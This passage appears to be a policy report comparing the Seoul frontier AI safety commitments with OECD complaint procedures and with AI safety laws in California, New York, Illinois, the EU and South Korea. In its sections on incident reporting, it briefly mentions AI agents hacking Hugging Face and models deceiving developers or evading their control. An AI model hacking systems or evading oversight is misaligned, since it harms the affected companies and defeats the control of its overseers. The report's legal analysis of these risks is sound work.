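The Seoul commitments are stricter in one respect, because paragraph IV accepts that some models may be too dangerous to build, whereas the Equator Principles website tells banks to assume that any project can comply, given enough willingness and time. But a bank can refuse a loan for someone else's project and lend elsewhere, while a developer that applies paragraph IV has to decide not to build its own model.

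Lenders could try to use contracts with AI companies in the same way. Signatories already finance data centres, and in June 2026 the Equator Principles (2026) published guidance for such projects. The guidance covers the data centres as construction projects, not the models trained in them. A lender could add a covenant on model safety, but it would have to choose which standard the contract uses. A promise to follow the developer's own framework would do little if the developer could rewrite the framework at any time, so the contract would need to fix a particular version or refer to a standard that someone else maintains.

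## Can outsiders bring a complaint under a voluntary standard?

Villagers who lose their land to a mine cannot enforce the mining company's loan contract with its bank, even if the bank has signed the Equator Principles. But they may be able to complain about the mining company or the bank under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as human rights, employment, the environment and bribery. They date from 1976, and governments added the complaint procedure in 2000.

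### Voluntary for companies, binding on governments

Under the current text (OECD, 2023), following the Guidelines is "voluntary and not legally enforceable" for companies, but the governments that adhere to them make a binding commitment to promote them. Each government must set up an office called a National Contact Point, staff and fund it, and let it hear complaints about companies. According to Canada's National Contact Point, 52 governments have endorsed the Guidelines, including every OECD member and others such as Brazil, Egypt and Kazakhstan.

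The binding part is fairly narrow. The detailed complaint procedures create no further obligations under international law, and governments can organise their Contact Points as they like. In 2025, 20 of the 52 each consisted of an official or a small team in one ministry, and four consisted of experts from outside government.

Companies do not sign the Guidelines, so a complainant does not have to show that a company promised to follow them. A company also cannot withdraw from the Guidelines, whereas four American banks withdrew from the Equator Principles.

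### From complaint to final statement

Any individual or organisation with an interest in the matter, in any country, can complain about a company that operates in or from a country with a Contact Point. Filing is free. Complaints cannot be anonymous, but complainants can ask the Contact Point to keep their identity confidential, according to Accountability Console's practical guide, *OECD NCP*. If the case involves several countries, their Contact Points agree on which will lead.

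The Contact Point first consults both sides and decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If so, it offers its "good offices", usually mediation, and then publishes a final statement. If the parties have settled, the Contact Point reveals the terms only as far as both agree. If they have not, the Contact Point should normally make recommendations, and it may also say whether the company followed the Guidelines if national law and its own rules allow it. Afterwards it should check what the company has done. The Contact Point has to publish its reasons even when it rejects a complaint at the start.

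A Contact Point cannot make a company attend, hand over documents, change its conduct or pay damages, so complainants get money only if the company agrees to pay. Neither side may publish what the other disclosed during the proceedings unless the other consents, the information is already public or national law requires disclosure. This may encourage a company to speak more freely, but it can also prevent complainants from publishing something important they learned.

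### How often do complaints succeed?

National Contact Points have handled more than 900 cases in 25 years, about problems in more than 110 countries, according to the OECD's *Large companies need to turn commitments to responsible business conduct into action* (2026). They received 120 new complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), its annual report for 2025, attributes most of the increase to individuals, who filed 71% of the new complaints. Contact Points also asked for training in handling complaints written by AI.

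| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cases that the Contact Point had accepted | 58% | 54% |
| Accepted cases that went to mediation | 32% | 40% |
| Mediated cases that ended in an agreement | 57% | 25% |
| Unsettled cases with a finding on the company's conduct | 12% | 30% |
| Average length of a concluded case | 35 months | 29 months |

Whether a complaint is accepted depends heavily on who brings it. Of the cases closed in 2025, Contact Points had accepted 86% of those from nongovernmental organisations (NGOs), 63% from trade unions and 39% from individuals. Only 56 cases were closed that year, so a few unusual complaints could change these shares noticeably.

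The OECD counts seven agreements in 2025, or one for every eight closed cases. Only about a dozen cases went to mediation and a quarter of those ended in an agreement, so the other agreements presumably came out of less formal talks. Cases most often ended without an agreement because the company refused mediation. This was the reason in 39% of unsettled cases, down from 59% a year earlier.

Cases took 29 months on average, about twice the OECD's recommended 12 to 14. Follow-up was planned for 16 of the cases concluded in 2024, but Contact Points reported on only six in 2025. Companies had carried out every recommendation in two of the six and none in two others, and the Contact Point drew no conclusion in the remaining two.

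### Heineken pays former workers in Congo

The Dutch brewer Heineken owns about 95% of Bralima, a brewer in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Between 1999 and 2003, during the country's civil war, Bralima dismissed many workers in the east. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Heineken & former workers in Democratic Republic of Congo reach agreement*, the workers alleged that Bralima had collaborated with the rebel movement that controlled the area instead of getting the labour ministry's permission for mass dismissals.

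Three former employees complained to the Dutch Contact Point on behalf of 168 workers in December 2015. The Dutch NGO SOMO and the Congolese NGO Afrewatch advised them. The Contact Point accepted the case in June 2016. Heineken then hired an expert in Congolese labour law whom the Contact Point had approved, and met the former employees twice, according to OECD Watch, an international network of campaign groups that monitors the Guidelines.

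The Dutch National Contact Point published its *Final Statement Former employees of Bralima vs. Bralima and Heineken* in August 2017, 20 months after the complaint. The two sides had reached an agreement but wanted to keep it confidential. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported the same day that Heineken had paid €1.1 million, or about €6,500 per worker if shared equally. Both sides called the outcome satisfactory, according to SOMO's *Historic agreement between Heineken and former Congolese workers*.

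A court might have been able to order more, but the workers had already waited well over a decade. Erkens (2018), in *After Fourteen Years the OECD NCP of The Netherlands Serves Justice*, treated the result as a success for the procedure. The lawyer Constance Kwant, in *Is Heineken truly brewing a better world*, questioned whether the procedure had struck the right balance between confidentiality and transparency. Secrecy probably made it easier for Heineken to pay, but it also made the case a less useful precedent for other workers. When four more former Bralima employees complained in 2019, the Dutch Contact Point rejected the case as an individual labour dispute with no wider implications for the Guidelines.

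### China Gold ignores the procedure

China Gold International Resources is a mining company based in Vancouver whose largest shareholder is a Chinese state-owned company. In March 2013, a landslide at its Gyama copper and gold mine in Tibet killed 83 workers. In January 2014, the Canada Tibet Committee, a campaign group, complained to Canada's Contact Point about safety, human rights and environmental damage.

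China Gold did not accept the Contact Point's offer of talks. While the case was open, Canada adopted a policy of withdrawing government support abroad from companies that refused to take part in such a process. The Contact Point closed the case without an agreement in April 2015, and China Gold became the first company to lose that support, which includes help from Canadian trade officials.

Losing Canadian diplomatic support is about the strongest penalty that any Contact Point case has led to, but it probably did China Gold little harm, and the complainants got no remedy. A company with a mine in China and a Chinese state shareholder needs Canadian diplomats less than most exporters do. Heineken, by contrast, had a famous brand and was answering to its home government's Contact Point.

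Most governments do not go as far as Canada did. In 2025 only 17% of Contact Points told the officials who decide on export credits and similar benefits how companies had behaved in a case. If more Contact Points did so, companies that expect to need an export credit might take the procedure more seriously. The OECD's *The business case for engaging with the National Contact Points* lists eligibility for government support as one reason for companies to take part.

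### Are the Contact Points independent and strong enough?

Campaigners have complained for years that the outcome depends too much on which Contact Point hears the case. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2021* (2022) found that only 32% of the community and NGO complaints it tracked that year had passed the initial assessment. The Korean Contact Point alone had rejected eight. None of the cases led directly to better conditions for those affected or any other tangible remedy.

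It is reasonable to worry about a Contact Point's independence when it sits inside a ministry that also promotes trade or investment. Capacity is also a concern, since Contact Points had an average of 1.79 full-time staff in 2025, ranging from a tenth of a post to seven. Governments agreed in the 2023 revision that every Contact Point should be equally effective, but according to *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, the improvements in the new procedures are mostly optional.

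The procedure seems to have improved. In SOMO's earlier report, *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*, campaigners asked for regular peer reviews and for findings against companies that refused to take part. Peer reviews have since become compulsory, and more cases end in findings. Contact Points accepted the overwhelming majority of the complaints that OECD Watch followed in 2024, according to its *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024*.

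The first compulsory round of peer reviews began in 2025 with eight countries. Denmark and Lithuania, for example, are reviewing the Netherlands. That year, eight Contact Points reviewed in the earlier voluntary round reported on 68 recommendations from their reviewers. They had carried out 36 fully, 25 partly and seven not at all, and had the most trouble with recommendations that called for more resources or a new structure.

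OECD Watch, a government, or the official business or trade union body at the OECD can also ask the organisation's Investment Committee to consider whether a Contact Point has handled cases properly. The committee cannot overturn a finding about a company. It decides by consensus, and the government concerned takes part but is expected not to block a decision except in exceptional circumstances. The Basel Committee is stricter, since a jurisdiction under review has no part in approving its own grade.

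A Contact Point can still be useful when nobody settles. In May 2025 the Dutch office found that Uber had not followed the Guidelines on drivers' earnings, account blocking or consultation, although the two sides had never agreed on terms for mediation. In the UK, three NGOs complained in 2019 that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers under its own voluntary standard, had readmitted a Thai company accused of human rights violations in Cambodia. The British Contact Point found against Bonsucro in 2022 and contacted both sides again in 2024. The two sides resumed talks in January 2025 and later reached an agreement.

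OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) acknowledges that many complaints have contributed to remedies or changed business practices, but concludes that voluntary standards are not enough and that governments should make them binding. That conclusion is hard to dispute for cases like China Gold, but the Congolese workers did receive a payment through the voluntary procedure after their other efforts had failed.

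### What the Guidelines ask of AI developers

The 2023 revision of the Guidelines extended the chapter on science and technology to cover the development, financing, sale, licensing and use of technology. Companies should carry out due diligence by looking for harm they might cause or contribute to, trying to prevent it and explaining what they have done. They should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. The commentary also encourages companies to consider the OECD's recommendation on AI, a set of principles for trustworthy systems. A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore struggle to argue that the Guidelines do not cover the risk.

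The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* followed on 19 February 2026. As Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, explains, it is meant to help companies apply both the Guidelines and the AI principles. It covers businesses that invest in, develop or use AI. It uses the six steps that the OECD recommends for due diligence in any industry:

1. Put responsible conduct into company policies and management systems.
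2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Tell the public and those affected what has been done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate.

The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI does not ask companies to file a report, unlike the voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the organisation's AI site, calls the guidance "internationally agreed" and "government-backed". OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* welcomes the focus on risk-based due diligence but criticises the text for failing to identify many of the risks that AI poses to people and the environment.

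No complaint to a Contact Point about a frontier model appears to be publicly known. The OECD counted 13 new cases in the information and communication sector in 2025. It says that cases in this sector include some involving companies active in AI, but it does not name the companies. Of the cases the OECD describes, the Uber case comes closest, because the Dutch office considered the risks of using algorithms to block drivers.

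People with a grievance against a developer may have better options than a Contact Point. After ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian user as having murdered two of his children, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to order the output deleted and the model corrected, and a Contact Point could not issue such an order. But data protection law covers only personal information, so nobody could use it to complain that a company had no plan for severe risks.

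### A complaint about an unpublished safety framework

Suppose an NGO complains to the French Contact Point about a French developer that signed the Seoul commitments and never published a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral was such a developer in June 2026. Contact Points hear complaints about the OECD Guidelines, so the NGO would have to argue that the company had not carried out due diligence, or had not explained how it was dealing with the risks. A breach of the Seoul text would not be enough on its own, but the NGO could cite the commitments as evidence that the developer had accepted the need for a safety framework and agreed to a deadline for publishing one.

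The Guidelines offer some support for such a complaint. The commentary on the consumer chapter encourages companies to tell the public about the "codes of conduct to which the enterprise subscribes" and to make sure their claims about social performance are accurate. The developer could reply that this is only encouragement, that it assesses risks privately, and that no harm has occurred. The first two points are reasonable, but the third is weak because the Guidelines also cover potential harm.

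The Contact Point would probably accept a well-documented complaint, judging by other Contact Points' record with NGOs. In mediation, the developer might agree to publish a framework by a certain date. It might instead show the NGO an internal document, which the NGO could not publish. If the developer refused to take part, the Contact Point could recommend publication and perhaps find that the company had not followed the Guidelines. It made such a finding against the fashion retailer Shein in September 2025. If the case took the 2025 average time, a complaint filed in December 2026 would end in May 2029, and the developer would probably have released several more models by then.

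A finding would also not guarantee a good framework. The company could publish a few vague pages, and the NGO would have to start over with the harder argument that they did not amount to due diligence. Still, the Contact Point would be applying a standard that the company had not written, which nobody does under the Seoul text.

The NGO's options would depend partly on where the developer is based.

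| Headquarters | Seoul signatories | Government adheres to the Guidelines | Contact Point's full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Yes | 2 to 3 |
| Canada | 1 | Yes | 2 to 3 |
| France | 1 | Yes | More than 3 |
| South Korea | 2 | Yes | More than 3 |
| China | 3 | No | None |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | No | None |

Fifteen of the twenty signatories are based in countries with a Contact Point, but only seven of the 52 Contact Points have made findings about a company's conduct in the last three years. The American office has traditionally not made such findings, so a complaint about one of the eleven American signatories would probably end in recommendations at most.

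The complaint procedure is weakest in the countries whose companies most often broke the Seoul promise to publish a framework. Of the six signatories that METR found without any framework in December 2025, three are from China and one is from the United Arab Emirates. Neither country has a Contact Point, so a complainant would need to show that the developer operates in a country that does. This is possible, since the French Contact Point took the case against Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean company, because of its business in France. It would be harder with a developer that has no office or staff abroad and only lets people download its models.

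## Which of the Seoul promises have become law?

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to ask a court to fine a large developer that has not published a safety framework or has not followed it. This is a faster way to get a framework published than a complaint to a National Contact Point, which is slow. Members of the Basel Committee promise to turn each standard into domestic rules, but the governments behind the Seoul commitments promised no legislation. Legislators could choose which ideas to adopt, and nobody is responsible for comparing the resulting laws with the original text.

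It is nearly accurate to say that American state laws took up the promises a company can keep by publishing a document and left out paragraph IV, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risk the company cannot control. That description is only partly accurate for laws elsewhere.

### The laws and whom they cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. He called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to match SB 53. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and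 colleagues, 2026).

EU member states gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced their Seoul commitments, so the Act did not derive from them. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The details are in a July 2025 Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the EU's request. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the Act and show how they do so by other means. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories signed at least part of the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

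South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. China's rules on generative AI are older than the commitments.

| Law | Who is covered | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500m in annual revenue | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
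| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All developers of such models; safety duties apply mainly above 10^25 calculations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Safety duties apply from 10^26 calculations | 30m won, about $20,000 | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
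| China, generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | 15 August 2023 |

The American threshold of 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) includes the computation used in later training that modifies the model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model can fall under the European safety duties but none of the American ones. Both thresholds are easier to apply than the Seoul definition, which depends on what rivals have built.

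The EU could fine a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, whereas one violation in California would cost it at most $1 million. The American laws require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations to report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue.

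### Publishing a framework and following it

Of these laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes closest to the Seoul text. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights, internal governance and the use of third parties. Without mentioning Seoul, the legislature credits the major developers in its findings with having already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but adds that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail.

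The Seoul commitments lacked a duty to comply. Under California's statute, a developer that breaks its own framework is now liable to a penalty, even if the framework goes further than the statute requires. The developer is also liable for materially false or misleading statements about how it is following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general therefore avoids the obstacles that the Federal Trade Commission would face in a deception case. But only the attorney general can bring a case, so a citizen who spots a broken promise has to persuade that office to act.

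SB 53 also makes the Seoul clause on changes a legal requirement with a deadline. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state does not have to approve the change, so a developer can still loosen an inconvenient requirement, as under the Seoul text, and can release a model under the looser requirement before publishing its justification.

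Companies can also choose which of their promises go into the enforceable document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for California's SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This separation lets a developer put its more ambitious promises in a document it can breach without automatically violating SB 53, though it may simply be tidy compliance work.

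Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. But California requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them. This small difference in wording could matter if the attorney general argues that a framework is too vague, a complaint the Midas Project made about most of the frameworks it graded.

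New York also chose a different kind of enforcer from California. SB 53 sends reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, while the RAISE Act creates an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The new office can write further rules. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the running costs. The statement covers ownership and contacts, not safety, and the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. Even so, the office looks more like a supervisor than anything else in American AI law does, because it has a list of the firms it is responsible for, a budget funded by those firms, and the power to require more of them.

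In the EU, developers that sign the Code's safety chapter send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act on general-purpose models. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore learn less under the European rules than under California's, while the regulator learns more. South Korea does not require developers to publish a framework. Developers above its threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry.

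### Who sets the thresholds?

Each company sets its own thresholds under paragraph II of the Seoul text, and still does under the American laws. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois copied the definition. It specifies which disasters a developer must plan for, but not how capable a model may be or how likely a disaster may become before the developer has to act.

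None of the laws contains the shared thresholds that governments agreed at Seoul to develop. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these were to include the point at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without mitigation. The laws use computing figures to determine who is covered, not to define what is too dangerous.

The Code of Practice goes somewhat further by requiring every signatory of the safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office can ask them to justify those criteria and can open proceedings if it thinks they have not met their duties under the Act.

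### Reporting incidents

The copy of the Seoul text in AGORA has no promise to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. The companies did promise to work toward sharing information and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, but legislators added the duty to report incidents to the authorities.

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe one has occurred. All three states require a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the Code of Practice, the reporting deadline ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

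The American definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This summer AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists several bills that lawmakers have proposed since. Nobody was reported hurt, so a duty to report would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the definition describes, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about that.

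All three states exempt these reports from freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised summaries. California's summaries are due annually from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029.

### Letting outsiders in

Paragraph VIII of the Seoul text commits companies to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. SB 53 closely follows this promise. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and must report, for each new model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently report that none did. New York's bill once required outside audits, but an earlier round of amendments removed that requirement.

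Illinois is the exception, because the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

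These rules deal with the crudest forms of capture, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and say whether the developer has substantially met the act's requirements, which include following its own framework. A developer that scrupulously follows a weak framework would probably pass.

California has tried to improve the supply of auditors instead. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to work out by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described them as "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. They would have to show technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess, and could lose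 their status for conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. CIO Dive reports that a companion bill creates a state registry of AI auditors.

The final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), rules out any requirement that developers hire an auditor and any liability solely for failing to meet the standards identified under the law. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case. This gives developers much less than the protection from lawsuits that Ball had proposed for certified developers. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a landmark, but his office also describes the framework as voluntary. The law may be most useful in Illinois, where developers will need competent auditors from the same month that California's criteria are due.

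The Code of Practice is stricter than California's law and, on testing the models themselves, stricter than Illinois's. Signatories of its safety chapter must normally have independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint experts to help.

### The promise to stop

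The provision of SB 53 closest to paragraph IV is the fourth of its ten subjects, which requires a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. The statute does not specify what the decision should be.

This was deliberate, because legislators in both California and New York had already passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of the law he signed a year later. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, contained a similar ban on deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul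 signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law, without the ban.

Her objection has some merit. A developer that faces a fine for taking an "unreasonable" risk needs to know roughly which risks count as unreasonable, and the tests for measuring a model's risk are still poor, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. Courts apply standards of reasonableness to other dangerous products, but usually after an accident and with years of similar cases to draw on. A duty to publish is far easier to write and enforce.

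The American laws do enforce the promise to stop, but only indirectly. Suppose a developer writes in its SB 53 framework that it will not release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until its safeguards have passed a particular test. If it releases the model anyway, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million because it broke its own framework. A developer that never made the promise faces no penalty for the same release. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make their commitments vaguer, though a $1 million fine may be too small to have much effect.

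The EU kept more of paragraph IV. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter commit to continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is very close to the Seoul wording and has the same weakness, because the company itself decides. Unlike the Seoul promise, it has a regulator behind it. The Commission can demand the documents, and it can restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it if the Act's requirements are not met. It can fine companies for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code, though it must take Code commitments into account when setting the amount. The power to fine dates only from August, so it is too early to know how the Commission will use it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

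South Korea's science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the fine for ignoring the order is trivial for any company that can afford to train such a model. China's security assessment can keep a public service off the market, but it mostly concerns harmful content and does not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

The table follows each promise into the five laws that deal with severe risk.

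| Promise | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | To the regulator; public summary where necessary | No |
| Follow it | Yes, with fines | Yes, with fines | From 2028, with fines | Under the Code | No framework to follow |
| Set thresholds | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses, from 2028 | Company chooses; regulator can challenge | No |
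| Explain changes | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days, from 2028 | To the regulator | No |
| Involve outside evaluators | Say how far | Say how far | Yearly audit from 2028 | Normally, under the Code | No |
| Do not develop or deploy above the threshold | No | No | No | Under the Code; regulator can also withdraw a model | No; minister can order violations to stop |
| Report incidents (not in the Seoul text) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, from 2027 | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Must have a system for handling them |

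On this evidence, the hypothesis holds for the three American states. The two vetoed or rewritten bills strengthen it, because governors removed the promise to stop after legislators had voted for it. In the EU, the promise survived in a document that companies sign and that the law backs only indirectly.

### A federal law for the United States?

The United States, home to most of the signatories, has no federal law on frontier AI safety. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

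Under the bill, large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo annual independent audits, according to BillTrack50. The very largest would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the verifier would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance and mitigations reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and could look at unredacted records at any time. This goes beyond Illinois, where the auditor checks only whether the developer has complied.

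A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. This would be the first American statute to deal directly with the situation in paragraph IV, but a developer would have to stop only when the government ordered it to, even if it had already reached its own threshold.

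The bill's test for an emergency order is loose, since it defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one. It would still be a written test, which Anthropic did not have when the Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 in June under export control law.

The bill would also override (pre-empt) state law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would move to the federal level. State legislators seem to have expected something like this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and all three states can accept incident reporting under an equivalent federal standard. Illinois requires that the federal standard also mandate independent audits.

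Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The elections of 3 November then gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors.

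A stricter bill is more likely to pass the new House but less likely to become law. Unless Congress passes the current bill before early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. In the Senate, the 56 Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. In September, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties but describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain under divided government. If Trahan loses Obernolte's support, she may lose some of the Republican votes she needs.

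Other bills in Congress deal more directly with shutting down AI systems or pausing development. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to oversee it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House in January and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

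### Britain, which announced the promises

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, although its government announced the Seoul commitments jointly with South Korea's government. On the day of the announcement, Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough when three of the four developers that had agreed to pre-release testing six months earlier had reportedly not yet provided it (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

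The Labour Party won the general election that July after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme. As of December 2026, no such bill is before Parliament, so London's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' permission. No Seoul signatory has its headquarters in Britain, so a British law would have to regulate foreign companies through their sales there, as the EU and South Korea already do.

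### How far do the laws differ?

American lawyers disagree about how much the state laws have in common. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's "another unique state standard". The ten subjects a framework must cover are almost word for word the same in all three laws, but the deadlines, filings, fees and audits differ. A developer could therefore publish one framework for all three states but would need a different compliance calendar for each.

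The differences between continents are larger. Europe's threshold for coverage is a tenth of America's, its fines are many times higher, and its regulator can order a model off the market. South Korea requires risk management but not a public framework. A company that fully complied with SB 53 could still fall short of the Code of Practice, which calls for outside testing and for not proceeding when the risk is unacceptable.

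Basel standards stay similar across countries because members promise to follow one text and review each other's rules against it, whereas the state AI laws are similar because New York and Illinois copied California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Californian text replaced much of the original New York act. Copying keeps laws similar only until a legislature wants to change something, as Illinois did with audits. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), the state's technology department must recommend updates to California's law every year in light of new technology and international standards.

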